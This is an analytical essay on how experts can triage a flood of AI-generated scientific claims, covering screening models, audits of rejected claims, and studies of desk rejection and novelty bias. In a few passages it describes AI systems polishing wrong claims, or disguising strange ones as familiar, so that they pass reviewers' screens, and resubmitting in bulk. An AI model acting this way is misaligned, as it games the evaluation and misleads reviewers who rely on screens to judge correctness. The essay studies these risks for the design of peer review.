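# Expert triage when AI systems generate scientific claims in bulk

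## What triage is and how it can lose a correct claim

Triage is the quick sorting of claims to decide which ones an expert will examine in full. The word comes from emergency medicine, where staff sort the injured when there are too few doctors to see everyone at once. Scientific journal editors have long done something similar when they look over each manuscript and send only some to specialist reviewers. The volume has grown now that AI systems draft papers, proofs and code at very little cost. Some of these systems, known as automated scientists, choose a question, run the work and write the paper with little human help.

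*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) argues that AI has made claims much easier to generate but not proportionally easier to verify. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), which looks at AI tools across the whole research cycle, similarly finds them better at producing research outputs than at verifying them.

### Why experts cannot read everything

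Suppose N claims arrive, each takes h hours to examine properly, and the qualified people have H hours in total. They can examine H/h claims, or a share H/(Nh) of them. Once Nh exceeds H, some claims won't be properly examined, and if nobody designs a rule for choosing which ones are, the choice will depend on order of arrival or the author's fame.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) allows two hours for a proper review and three reviews for each paper, which comes to about 184,000 expert hours for 2026, or 92 working years. The hours needed to review the 2021 submissions at that rate would have been enough to fully review 30% of the 2026 submissions.

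A conference can try to raise H by recruiting reviewers more widely, but the extra reviewers tend to be less expert. Bergstrom and Gross (2026) include this effect in a model of journals in *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*. In their model, overload makes review less accurate, which leads more authors to submit to journals that would otherwise probably reject their papers, and these submissions increase the load further.

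The alternative is to lower h. Mathematics has one good way to do this, the formal proof, which has no equivalent in clinical trials. A formal proof is written in code that a program such as Lean can check step by step, so the expert mostly has to confirm that the code states the intended theorem and that the theorem is worth having.

Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, models what happens if h stays fixed. Readers with a fixed amount of attention can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. As the effort of writing a paper falls towards zero, the number of papers grows without limit, but readers still check the same number, so the share they check falls towards zero. An author's reputation then determines whether anyone uses the paper. If AI instead reduces the effort of checking faster than the effort of writing, the share checked rises. Triage is therefore unavoidable only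 while writing outpaces checking.

### The screen and its errors

The screen is the test used to sort submissions. At a journal, it is often an editor's quick look, and a paper that fails is desk-rejected, meaning that the editor rejects it without sending it to reviewers. Künzli, von dem Knesebeck and colleagues (2026) recall in *Desk Rejection Decisions* that when the *International Journal of Public Health* had an annual quota of articles, the managing editor told the editor on duty how many manuscripts could go forward that month, sometimes as few as 3–10% of those expected. The journal's capacity therefore determined how many manuscripts passed, and the editor decided only which ones.

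Preprints are papers made public before peer review, and their only screen may be a rule about who can submit. The screen can also be an AI reviewer, which is a language model that writes a review of a paper or scores it. *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) describes such models as a first-pass filter for journals and for preprints, which often get no editorial check.

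A screen can pass a wrong claim, which wastes expert hours, or turn away a correct one, which is called a false rejection. How much either error matters depends on the base rate, the share of submitted claims that are correct. When correct claims are rare, most claims that pass even a fairly good screen are wrong.

An unprecedented claim is one that departs from what experts in the field know or expect, whether it is right or wrong. The unfamiliarity penalty is the amount by which a screen marks a claim down for being unprecedented. One plausible source of the penalty is the reviewers' own expertise. *Peer review*, a May 2026 essay on refereeing in radiology, observes that reviewers are experts in what already exists, so they may call an unusual idea "insufficiently validated" when nothing is wrong with it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *Selection Problems in the Presence of Implicit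 Bias*, model a similar penalty in hiring, where a committee underestimates some candidates' potential because of the group they belong to. Their model divides the estimate by a constant, whereas the unfamiliarity penalty subtracts a constant, but the effect on a shortlist is similar.

The size of the penalty in real screening is an empirical question. It could even be negative, since editors also reject papers for lacking originality.

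### Three comparisons

The worry that heavy triage buries the most original work runs three comparisons together, and they can come out differently for the same screen.

If the screen rejects correct unprecedented claims more often than correct familiar ones, the literature that gets through will be more conventional than the correct work submitted.

(b) Does it reject correct unprecedented claims more often than wrong claims of all kinds? This would be much worse, because a reader looking for correct unprecedented claims would do better to search the rejects than the claims that passed.

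(c) Does the screen reject correct unprecedented claims more often than wrong claims that are equally unprecedented? This comparison holds novelty constant, so it tests whether the screen can tell correct unprecedented claims from wrong ones.

People who complain about conservative reviewers usually have evidence for (a) and talk as though they had shown (b).

### A worked illustration

The following invented numbers illustrate the three comparisons. Of 10,000 claims, 9,000 are wrong and familiar in kind, 950 are correct and familiar, and 50 are correct and unprecedented, so the base rate of correct claims is 10%. The screen gives each claim a score, and the scores in each group follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. Wrong claims average 0 and correct familiar claims average 1.5. The difference between these averages is the screen's power to tell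 right from wrong. Correct unprecedented claims average 0.5, so the unfamiliarity penalty is 1. A claim goes to an expert if its score is above the pass mark.

| Group | Claims | Mean score | Pass at mark 1 | Pass at mark 2 | Pass at mark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, familiar in kind | 9,000 | 0 | 15.9% (1,428) | 2.3% (205) | 0.13% (12) |
| Correct, familiar | 950 | 1.5 | 69.1% (657) | 30.9% (293) | 6.7% (63) |
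| Correct, unprecedented | 50 | 0.5 | 30.9% (15) | 6.7% (3.3) | 0.6% (0.3) |
| All claims | 10,000 | | 21.0% (2,100) | 5.0% (501) | 0.8% (76) |

A power of 1.5 is roughly realistic for a screen working near the limit of its ability, though a stronger model would presumably do better. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested AI screens on solutions to research-level mathematics problems, deliberately using models too weak to solve such problems reliably. With one of these models and false rejections limited to 5%, a simple vote among repeated AI judgments caught 36% of the invalid solutions, and a method that first proposes specific errors and then checks each one caught 58%. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spreads, these results would imply powers of about 1.3 and 1.85.

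A stricter pass mark increases the relative advantage of familiar correct claims over unprecedented ones. A familiar correct claim is 2.2 times as likely to pass as an unprecedented one at a mark of 1, 4.6 times as likely at 2, and almost 11 times as likely at 3. This happens because the tail of the normal curve thins faster further out, so a fixed handicap reduces the chance of passing by a larger factor when the mark is higher. In percentage points the gap shrinks, from 38 to 24 to 6, but only because nearly everything fails at the top mark. The ratio is the better guide for someone with a correct and strange result.

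Raising the pass mark increases the advantage of correct unprecedented claims over wrong ones. They pass about twice as often as wrong claims at a mark of 1, and between four and five times as often at a mark of 3. This is because, with a penalty of 1 and a power of 1.5, their average score is still half a point higher, and a stricter mark favours the group with the higher average.

#### What the usual measures miss

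Accuracy, the share of claims the screen sorts correctly, is a poor measure at this base rate. Rejecting all 10,000 claims unread would be 90% accurate, but the screen with a pass mark of 1, which delivers two-thirds of the correct claims to experts, is 82% accurate.

Nie and colleagues make this objection and propose counting the claims that experts must read for each correct claim they keep:

1 + (1 − p)(1 − TNR) / (p(1 − FNR))

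Here p is the base rate, TNR (the true negative rate) is the share of wrong claims that the screen rejects, and FNR (the false negative rate) is the share of correct claims that it rejects. In the illustration, raising the mark from 1 to 2 to 3 lowers the number of readings per correct claim from 3.1 to 1.7 to 1.2, so tightening the screen looks efficient by this measure. But the number of readings per correct *unprecedented* claim rises from 136 to 150 to 244.

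A lottery is a useful baseline for these figures because it has no power and no penalty. *Can We Volunteer Out of the Peer Review Crisis?* (2026) studies a similar scheme, in which authors agree to a chance of random rejection before review to reduce reviewers' workload. Drawing claims at random from the 10,000 would take an average of 200 readings per correct unprecedented claim, however many were drawn. At a mark of 3, then, the screen sends experts fewer correct unprecedented claims than a lottery would. It still tends to rank these claims above wrong ones, but correct familiar claims take most of the top places.

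Nie and colleagues recommend a less strict screen, which would first set a firm limit on false rejections and then pass as few wrong claims as possible. This is sensible, but the limit applies to correct claims on average. To hold false rejections at 5% in the illustration, the pass mark has to drop to about −0.24. The screen then rejects 4% of correct familiar claims and 23% of correct unprecedented ones, and leaves the experts about 6,300 claims to read.

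Adding reviewers does not solve this either. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that in their model, a taste shared by every reader counts as quality, whether or not it is right. Averaging scores reduces the errors on which readers differ, but not a penalty they all apply. Suppose three readers score each claim, their errors are independent and account for the whole spread, and the pass mark is set so that 501 claims pass, as before. The pass rate for correct familiar claims rises from 31% to 49%. For correct unprecedented claims it falls from 6.7% to 3.9%, since some had passed only because a single reader happened to score them high.

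#### When the screen sorts backwards

The average score of correct unprecedented claims is the power minus the penalty, while wrong familiar claims average zero. If both groups' scores have the same spread, correct unprecedented claims do worse only when the penalty exceeds the power. If the penalty rises to 2, their average falls to −0.5. At a pass mark of 2, 0.6% of them pass, compared with 2.3% of wrong familiar claims.

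That reversal also depends on how many of the wrong claims are unprecedented. In the illustration, all the wrong claims are of a familiar kind, but many real ones, such as those mailed to physics departments, are not. The penalty applies to these too, which lowers the overall pass rate for wrong claims. With a penalty of 2 and a pass mark of 2, the reversal holds only if fewer than about 73% of the wrong claims are unprecedented.

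The penalty lowers the scores of correct and wrong unprecedented claims equally, so the correct ones still score 1.5 higher on average, however large the penalty is. With a pass mark of 2 and a penalty of 1, a correct unprecedented claim has a 6.7% chance of passing, compared with 0.13% for a wrong one.

This last result assumes that the screen keeps its full power to tell correct claims from incorrect ones on unfamiliar ground, which it may not. Kuhle models an AI reviewer with no such power. It accepts every paper that agrees with its own answer and a fixed fraction of those that disagree, whether or not they are correct. Correct dissenting papers therefore fare no better than incorrect ones. When the AI's answer is wrong, every correct paper disagrees with it, so the reviewer accepts all the wrong papers and only a fraction of the correct ones. The assumption is extreme, but treating agreement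 as quality is a recognisable way for a screen to fail.

### Unequal spreads and polished errors

Assuming equal spreads simplifies the analysis, but dropping that assumption changes the results. In *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020) consider two groups of candidates with the same average quality, where the evaluator's estimates are noisier for one group than for the other. Whenever the evaluator picks fewer than half of the candidates, the group with the narrower spread of scores is under-represented, even without any bias against it. This happens because noisier estimates are more likely to land far enough above the average to be selected.

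For unprecedented claims, this could go either way. If readers disagree strongly about them, their scores spread widely and some pass by chance. If the correct unprecedented claims in the illustration have a spread of 1.5, their pass rate at a mark of 2 rises from 6.7% to 15.9%. Above a mark of 3.5, they pass more often than correct familiar claims do, despite the penalty. Scores for wrong unprecedented claims would presumably spread out as well, so more of those claims would also reach the experts.

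If readers instead give every strange claim much the same cautious, fairly low score, the spread is narrow. With a spread of 0.5, correct unprecedented claims pass less often than wrong familiar ones at every mark above 1. The penalty is still only 1 and the power still 1.5, so the narrower spread is enough to cause this reversal.

There is slight evidence that editors disagree with each other. Künzli and colleagues, the editors and office staff of a public-health journal, had its three chief editors independently judge the same 30 manuscripts. All three agreed on 43% of them, and the main source of dispute was soft criteria such as "novelty" and "originality". The sample is small and comes from one journal, and disagreeing about whether a paper is novel isn't quite the same as disagreeing about whether a novel paper is right.

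Polishing can also raise a wrong claim's score without making the claim any less wrong. *AI for Auto-Research* warns that fluent prose can conceal weak reasoning, and that automated reviews can be coherent while missing decisive flaws in method. An author or AI system that revises a paper until it passes a screen reduces the screen's power. If polish raised the score of every wrong claim in the illustration by a little over half a point, the power would fall below the penalty, and wrong claims would pass more often than correct unprecedented ones.

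Wrong claims as a whole can pass more often than correct unprecedented ones even when only some of the wrong claims are polished. Suppose a fraction of the wrong claims score just like correct familiar ones and the rest stay as they were. For this to happen, that fraction has to exceed 28% at a pass mark of 1, 15% at a mark of 2, and only 7% at a mark of 3. So raising the pass mark, the usual response to a flood of polished but empty papers, also reduces the number of highly polished ones needed to produce this result.

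### What an audit of rejects costs

None of these error rates can be determined from the claims that pass. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives the example of a small lender whose records showed which approved applicants repaid their loans, but not whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes a closely related problem long known in medicine, verification bias, which arises when only patients whom a doctor already suspects of having a disease get the definitive test for it.

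The remedy is to fully examine a random sample of rejected claims and measure how many were wrongly rejected. Lawyers routinely do this with documents and call it elusion testing. In an American patent case in 2023, the company Deal Genius searched its email for relevant documents and set 590,706 aside. It then read a random 2,397 of those and found two that were relevant, a rate of 0.08%. Across the whole pile, that rate means about 490 missed documents (with two finds, the plausible range is roughly 60 to 1,800), compared with the 54 the company had handed over. Favro, the court's special master, points out in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* that when relevant items are rare and the pile is large, a low rate is no reason to stop looking. One further search of the pile had already found 28 more relevant documents.

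Correct, unprecedented claims are rare among the rejected claims, so an audit has to be large to find them. At a pass mark of 2, the screen in the illustration rejects about 9,499 claims, of which 46.7, or about one in 203, are correct and unprecedented. Auditors would have to examine about 600 rejects in full to have a 95% chance of finding even one. The screen passed only 501 claims, so the audit would more than double the experts' work. Finding one also wouldn't be enough to estimate the rate, since an estimate accurate to within 50% either way would take about 2,350 examinations, a quarter of the rejects.

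An audit of false rejections in general needs a far smaller sample, since about one reject in 14 is correct and familiar. A sample of 100 would probably contain about seven of those, enough for a rough estimate of the screen's overall error, but would have only a 39% chance of containing at least one correct unprecedented claim. An organisation could run that audit every year, publish a respectable false-rejection rate, and learn almost nothing about comparison (a) and even less about (b).

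Sampling the near misses helps less than one might hope, because the penalty has spread correct, unprecedented claims throughout the rejects. They make up one in 132 of the rejects that scored between 1 and 2, and about one in 300 of those that scored below zero. It would be better to sort the rejects by how unusual they are and sample the unusual ones heavily. This requires someone to label claims as unprecedented without considering whether they seem right.

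The experts who audit rejected claims can also bias the result. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, from ACEDS, an association of legal document-review specialists, lists as one source of error the bias of reviewers who know that every document they check has already been rejected. Experts auditing rejected proofs are in the same position, and they may well share the screen's bias against unfamiliar work. Mixing the sampled rejects with claims that passed, without telling the experts which are which, addresses the first problem. This adds little work, because the claims that passed were due for a full examination anyway.

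## What desk rejection and peer review have lost

Authors usually send a rejected paper to another journal, and if it is published there, its citations provide a partial check on the first journal's decision. Kyle Siler, Kirby Lee and Lisa Bero used such citations in the best-known study of what editors turn away, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* at the end of 2014. They followed 1,008 manuscripts submitted in 2003 and 2004 to three leading medical journals, the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, the *British Medical Journal* and *The Lancet*.

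### Three medical journals and their most cited rejects

The three journals accepted 62 of the manuscripts and rejected 946. According to *Peer review could reject breakthrough manuscripts, study shows* (2014), a Phys.org news report that reprints the study's abstract, 722 of the rejects fell at the editor's desk at one or more of the journals, and other journals later published 757. That leaves 189 with no citation record to examine. (The abstract gives 808 published articles in all, slightly fewer than the 819 these figures add up to.)

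On average, the journals chose well. The papers they accepted were cited more than the ones they rejected, and rejected papers that had reached reviewers were cited more than desk-rejected ones. Manuscripts that reviewers had scored low were cited less, whether or not the journal accepted them. But the 14 most cited papers had all been rejected, 12 of them by editors without review.

Choosing papers by lottery would have given much the same result for the top 14. If the journals had drawn their 62 papers at random from the 819 that eventually appeared in print, they would have picked one of the top 14 on average, and none about a third of the time. Editors desk-rejected 12 of the 14, but they desk-rejected 76% of all the papers the journals rejected, so a random 14 of those would include ten or eleven desk rejections. The study therefore gives no sign that editors selected against the best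 papers. It does suggest that the journals could sort the best papers only weakly or not at all, though they could sort ordinary ones. A sample of 14 papers is too small to tell which.

The journals did have one advantage over a lottery, the "halo effect" that Paine and Fox (2018) describe in *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact*, in which authors disproportionately cite articles from prominent journals. Publication in *The Lancet* therefore raises a paper's citation count whatever its merit. The 14 papers reached the top of the citation counts without that help.

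Citation counts don't show how many of the 14 were false rejections. They measure how much other authors used a paper, and a paper can be useful or famous without being right. Researchers may cite a flawed trial repeatedly to dispute it, while almost nobody cites a correct negative result. The editors may also have rejected the 14 without doubting their findings. Bloom wrote *Peer review and gatekeeping* (2014) as executive editor of *The BMJ*, one of the three journals. She says that judging whether authors did the work properly is a technical question that needs specialists, but that editors routinely decide for themselves what will interest a journal's readers. Her journal's editors look for things like potential impact on clinical practice and don't try to predict citations.

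Siler and his colleagues suggested that journals have trouble with unconventional work. Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn’t imply lack of article importance* (2014) gives this as one of several explanations and adds that a highly cited article need not be important. Bloom thinks nobody can be sure what the finding means without examining the individual articles.

For triage, a rejection for lack of interest has the same immediate effect as a rejection for error, since no specialist examines the claim. *Checkability and the Editorial Gate*, a 2026 paper critical of desk rejection, describes the usual case as one editor's quick decision, often based on the title, the abstract and a brief inspection.

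#### Larger samples

Paine and Fox studied the same question in 146 ecology journals. They asked 52,543 authors where their papers, published between 2009 and 2015, had been submitted before being accepted, and received 10,580 usable histories. Their results were much more favorable to editors. Of the rejected manuscripts that authors then took to a less prominent journal, only 3.8% received more citations than the median article in the journal that had rejected them. Only 9.2% of rejected manuscripts reached the top tenth of the journal that published them.

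Paine and Fox count both as low error rates. But a tenth of any journal's papers are in its top tenth by definition, so the 9.2% means that rejected manuscripts got there almost as often as other papers. Weaker competition helped them, since 78% of resubmissions went to a journal with a lower impact factor (the average number of citations its recent articles receive). Even so, an earlier rejection was a very weak predictor of whether a paper would reach the top tenth of its new journal, and the medical journals' results look similar.

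Other results from the survey do favour editors. Manuscripts that became highly cited were 23% as likely as ordinary ones to have been desk-rejected and 41% as likely to have been rejected after review, so by this measure editors did better alone than with reviewers' reports. Some of the gap between highly cited and ordinary manuscripts may be circular. Paine and Fox classed a manuscript as high-impact by comparing its citations with those of papers in the journal that judged it, and a paper rejected by a prominent journal usually appears somewhere with fewer readers, so the rejection itself can make the paper look ordinary.

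A smaller study had similar findings to Paine and Fox. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* tracked papers that the *Journal of Artificial Societies and Social Simulation* had rejected. Those later published in other journals averaged about 14 citations, compared with 34 for the journal's own articles. But their citation counts varied widely, and 38% of those published in journals with a higher impact factor were cited more than the journal's own articles from the same year.

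All of these studies leave out papers that were never published. Paine and Fox surveyed only authors who had eventually published, and where they could compare authors' reports with journal records, the reported rejection rate was only 58–71% of the true one. Paine and Fox suspect that the missing papers are mostly weak, in which case their figures understate how well editors do. They are probably right about most of these papers, but this is still a guess, and any correct claim that was never published would be in this group.

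*Editorial and peer review dynamics at elite general science journals* (Zhang, LaBerge and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest evidence on what editors respond to when they decide at a glance. It analysed more than 110,000 submissions made to *Science* and *Science Advances* between 2015 and 2020. Editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* without review, according to the University of Vermont's account of the work. Papers whose corresponding author worked at one of the most prestigious institutions were accepted 11.6% of the time, compared with 3.4% for the least prestigious. Papers with ten or more authors were three times as likely to be published as those with five or fewer.

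These gaps were generally wider at the editor's desk than in peer review. Authors from elite institutions got past editors more easily, but reviewers then rejected them more often, as one would expect if editors had held them to a lower standard. Zhang and colleagues could not measure manuscript quality, so they make no causal claim. Zhang thinks that real differences in quality and deference to status both contribute. If deference to status does contribute, screening depends more on the author's name as the time for each paper shrinks.

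### Does novelty count against a paper?

The cleanest test of whether screens mark a claim down for being unprecedented comes from grant-giving. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) worked with an American medical school that was awarding research grants for endocrine-related disease. They recruited 142 researchers from inside and outside the disease area and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals to evaluate, which gave 2,130 judgments. Evaluators didn't know whose proposal they were reading or who else was reading it.

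The design could distinguish noise from penalty, which the previous section treated separately. If unfamiliarity only makes a proposal harder to judge, evaluators' scores should scatter more widely around the same average. Boudreau and colleagues found that highly novel proposals instead got lower scores on average. So did proposals close to the evaluator's own specialty, apparently because experts see more of what could go wrong. Closeness lowered scores by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale, and novelty had a comparable effect.

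After Boudreau and colleagues removed differences between proposals and between evaluators, an evaluator's scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. An effect of 1.1 points is therefore about 0.65 standard deviations for a single reader, somewhat smaller than the penalty of 1 in the worked illustration.

This result has two limits. First, only the most novel proposals lost marks, while at the low end a little more novelty raised the score. Second, the study randomly assigned evaluators to proposals but could not randomize how novel the proposals were. Boudreau and colleagues tried a series of statistical controls, but say they can't rule out that very novel proposals have worse prospects on average. If so, the lower scores partly reflect good judgment.

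In *Bias against novelty in science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied published papers, counting a paper as novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, and their citations varied more. According to a summary in Social Science Space, moderately novel papers became more likely than usual to be top-cited only after at least nine years. Recognition came from other fields, while the paper's home field cited it no more than usual. Highly novel papers had also appeared in journals with impact factors 18% lower than those of the journals that published comparable papers.

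The delay limits what the audits above could detect. The ecology papers had been in print for only three to nine years when Paine and Fox published their study. If editors had rejected moderately novel work that later proved important, the citation counts would have missed much of it. The medical study covered roughly a decade, which is better but still not long.

Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022) report a result that goes the other way in *Is novel research worth doing?* They obtained review files for rejected as well as accepted manuscripts, which few researchers have had. The files covered 20,538 submissions to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports* and 6,785 to 47 physics journals. For every pair of journals in a manuscript's reference list, they calculated how unusual the pairing was compared with random combinations. They measured a manuscript's novelty by the score at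 the tenth percentile, among its more unusual pairs, and its conventionality by the median score. A manuscript could therefore rank high on both by making a few odd connections inside an otherwise ordinary reference list.

The most novel fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 5.9 percentage points higher than the least novel fifth, when the average was 32%. At the desk, editors sent the most novel fifth out for review 5.6 points more often, and 14.5 points more often at *Cell*. Reviewers' recommendations barely depended on novelty across the pooled journals, so the advantage came mostly from editors, who favoured novel papers even when reviewers were equally enthusiastic. Jared Wadley noted in the University of Michigan's report on the study that reviewers also did not disagree more about novel manuscripts.

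Conventionality helped far more than novelty, though. The most conventional fifth of manuscripts had an acceptance rate 19.9 percentage points above that of the least conventional fifth. *Cell* was an exception and preferred less conventional papers. Journals most favored manuscripts that made some unusual connections but whose other references were conventional.

#### Why the studies disagree

The papers disagree less than their titles suggest. The evaluators in the medical school were reading proposals, which contained ideas but no results, whereas a journal editor reads finished work. Teplitskiy and colleagues cite an argument by Gross and Bergstrom that novel ideas can win when their authors have results to persuade a properly sceptical reader. An evaluator who has only the idea must judge it by how plausible it sounds, which depends heavily on what is already known.

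The studies also look at different parts of the novelty range. Boudreau and colleagues found the penalty only at the extreme, whereas the most novel fifth of submissions to a journal includes many papers that are only slightly unusual. A penalty on the strangest 1% could easily go undetected in that group. Authors also choose where to submit, and someone with a very strange result may never try *Cell*. The lower impact factors that Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found could therefore come from authors aiming lower as well as from editors rejecting their papers, and data on published papers alone can't separate these explanations.

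My reading of the journal studies would be more cautious if their measure of novelty were closer to the thing in question.

These studies provide little evidence about unprecedented claims. An unusual pairing of journals in a paper's reference list shows that the paper combines distant literatures, but its conclusion may still surprise nobody. A paper that contradicts what its whole field believes may have an ordinary reference list. None of the studies separated correct novel papers from incorrect ones, so they are evidence about whether screens prefer familiar work, but not about whether wrong claims fare better than strange correct ones.

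Novelty may also delay a paper even where it doesn't hurt the paper's chance of acceptance. Liang, Mao and Li studied some 700,000 publications and found that journals took longer to handle the more novel ones, according to an essay in Information Matters (2022).

### How much of a verdict is chance

In 2014 and again in 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The conference accepted roughly a quarter of submissions in those years, so two committees choosing at random would have rejected about 75% of the papers that the other accepted. The actual rate was about a third lower.

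The result also fits the model of scores used earlier. If each committee gives a paper a normally distributed score and accepts the top quarter, 50% disagreement implies a correlation of a little over 0.5 between the two committees' scores. Almost half of the variation in scores then comes from which committee reviews a paper. The conference grew several-fold between 2014 and 2021, so it is mildly reassuring that the disagreement rate hardly changed.

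A shared dislike of unfamiliar work would also raise agreement between committees, so the half they share isn't all sound judgment. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, list low agreement between reviewers and resistance to heterodox findings among the long-known faults of human review, and they note a similar worry that AI reviewers fail to reward novelty. An author can get round low agreement by resubmitting, but that helps much less when all the reviewers share the same resistance.

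### Where attention goes after publication

A paper that passes every screen may still go unread. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this becomes more likely as a field grows. They give two reasons. Overloaded readers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, so an idea that fits none of those papers gets less attention. And when new ideas arrive too quickly, they compete with one another before any can gain a following. Chu and Evans compare this to a sandpile, where a slowly falling grain can occasionally set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but grains that fall fast cause many small slides that keep each other from spreading far.

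The study used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects to compare years when a subject produced few papers with years when it produced many.

| Measure | Smaller field | Larger field |
|---|---|---|
| Share of citations going to the top 1% of papers, electrical engineering | 8.6% (10,000 papers a year) | 16.7% (100,000 a year) |
| Share going to the least cited half, electrical engineering | 43.7% (10,000 a year) | just over 20% (100,000 a year) |
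| Year-to-year rank correlation of the 50 most cited papers | 0.25 (1,000 a year) | 0.74 (100,000 a year) |
| Share of new papers that disrupt more than they develop | 49% (1,000 a year) | 13% (100,000 a year) |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the order of the 50 most cited papers never changed. Under the measure of disruption, a paper counts as disruptive if later authors cite it without citing the works it built on, and as developing earlier work if they cite both together.

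Chu and Evans estimate that papers published in 1980 that eventually joined the 0.1% most cited took a median of nine years to get there in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than a year in a field with 100,000. This matters for strange but correct claims because Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that novel papers usually gain recognition slowly, and that slow route to the top had almost disappeared in the larger field.

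There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. Fields grow as they age, so an apparent effect of size could be an effect of age. In their supplementary material, Chu and Evans also consider whether settled opinion might cause growth, because a young field may try many directions and then grow once it settles on a fruitful one. They find an effect of size after accounting for time, and they find that veteran researchers cite famous papers more in crowded years, which a change of generation could not explain. They still say that they cannot rule out other causes. The fields they study are also very broad, and a specialist may keep up with one part of electrical engineering even when the field as a whole appears stagnant.

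Some of the pattern may come from the measures themselves. A list of 50 papers covers a much smaller share of a large field than of a small one, and the papers in that smaller share have far higher citation counts, so random fluctuations are less likely to change their order. Long reference lists distort the disruption measure by making a later paper more likely to share at least one reference with the paper it cites. As with the medical journals, citations also don't show whether a paper is right.

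A blog post on the study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science (PNAS)* (2021), accepts the hypothesis except for advances that a single investigator or small laboratory can easily validate. Its examples are the gene-editing tool CRISPR and deep learning, which both spread quickly through very large fields. People could try them and see whether they worked, so they didn't need to wait for their field's opinion.

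### Second chances for authors and machines

Most of the rejected papers in these studies were still published, but later. Teplitskiy and colleagues mention that *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces, as "too removed from reality". Fermi published it elsewhere. Other journals published 80% of the manuscripts that the three medical journals had rejected. In the ecology survey, authors whose papers had been rejected at least once tried 2.42 journals on average and waited 478 days from first submission to publication.

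Rejection is harder on grant applicants than on people who have already written a paper, because the proposed work may never be done. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers abandon between a third and a half of rejected proposals, along with the lines of research behind them.

Resubmission helps because so much of each verdict is chance. The worked illustration can be extended to five journals by assuming that half of the variance in a claim's score carries over from one journal to the next, roughly in line with the NeurIPS results, and that every journal sets its pass mark at 2. A correct unprecedented claim then has a 6.7% chance of passing at the first journal and about a 21% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. For a correct familiar claim, the chance rises from 31% to about 65%. Resubmission therefore reduces the familiar claim's advantage from 4.6 times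 the chance of passing to about three times, but most correct unprecedented claims still fail at all five journals.

Repeated attempts help wrong claims too. With five attempts each, the pass rate for wrong familiar claims rises from 2.3% to about 8%, so in the illustration roughly 760 wrong claims reach experts instead of 205. Among human authors, the delay limits resubmission. Each rejection added about 234 days in the ecology survey, and people seldom spend that long on a result they have stopped believing in. A machine, or the company running it, can resubmit with almost no effort or expense, so its persistence doesn't indicate whether it has good reason to persist. If bulk claimants all took five attempts, editors would face up to five times the submissions and would have to raise the pass mark again.

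Authors also find allies, sometimes through peer review. *Peer Review and the Diffusion of Ideas* (2025) examined ten years of complete records from one medical journal, covering 37,000 submissions and 551,000 review records, and found that just inviting someone to review a paper helped spread its ideas. The invitation contains only a short description of the paper, but it reaches a specialist. A desk-rejected paper never gets this exposure. Its author can still give talks, write to colleagues, or look for readers in another field, where novel papers tend to find them.

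A single claim among thousands from a machine has no advocate. The company that released it has a stake in the whole batch and little reason to spend months defending any one claim. A mathematician or biologist might adopt the claim and argue for it, but they would first have to find it and read enough to be convinced, and triage has removed that step. A claim posted online stays available, and a later model may well reach the same result, but neither helps much if each new copy goes through the same screening.

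Unlike a human author, a machine can answer a reader's questions within minutes, at any hour, for every claim at once. This could be very useful, judging by what reviewers and authors argue about. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demanding peer review is associated with higher impact in published science*, used a language model to analyze the published review correspondence of *Nature Communications* papers from 2017 to 2024. Reviewers applied most of their pressure in the first round, and directed it more at the core claims than at presentation. With a machine as the author, an expert could complete that first round in an afternoon. But the expert has to be willing to start, and somebody still has to judge the answers, which may be fluent and wrong. The study also covers only papers that the journal went on to publish, so it can't show how often a good answer saves a paper that would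 otherwise have been rejected.

An AI system can also polish its claim by making it look familiar, citing the expected papers and presenting the strange part as a small step from known work. This would probably raise the claim's chances of acceptance, even if the claim were wrong, because most of the journals in the study by Teplitskiy and colleagues strongly favoured conventional reference lists.

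Formal proof can't support a wrong claim in the same way. Once Lean accepts a proof, readers don't need to rely on the author's name or their own sense of what is plausible to judge whether the theorem, as coded, is correct. Formal proof is an extreme case of the easily validated advance, and of the results that Gross and Bergstrom think can persuade a sceptic. An editor can still reject a correct proof as uninteresting, just as *The BMJ* can reject a sound trial.

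Scientific claims are harder to verify outside mathematics. For a computational result, a machine can supply data and code that a reader can rerun in an hour, but this confirms only the calculation's output, not the paper's interpretation of the data. For a claim about a drug, the equivalent of running a proof checker is another trial, which requires new patients and often takes years.

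## Journals with too few reviewers and less informative manuscripts

The editors in those studies chose among papers that people had spent months writing. Since then, submissions have outgrown the supply of reviewers, and a manuscript's appearance has become a less reliable guide to its content.

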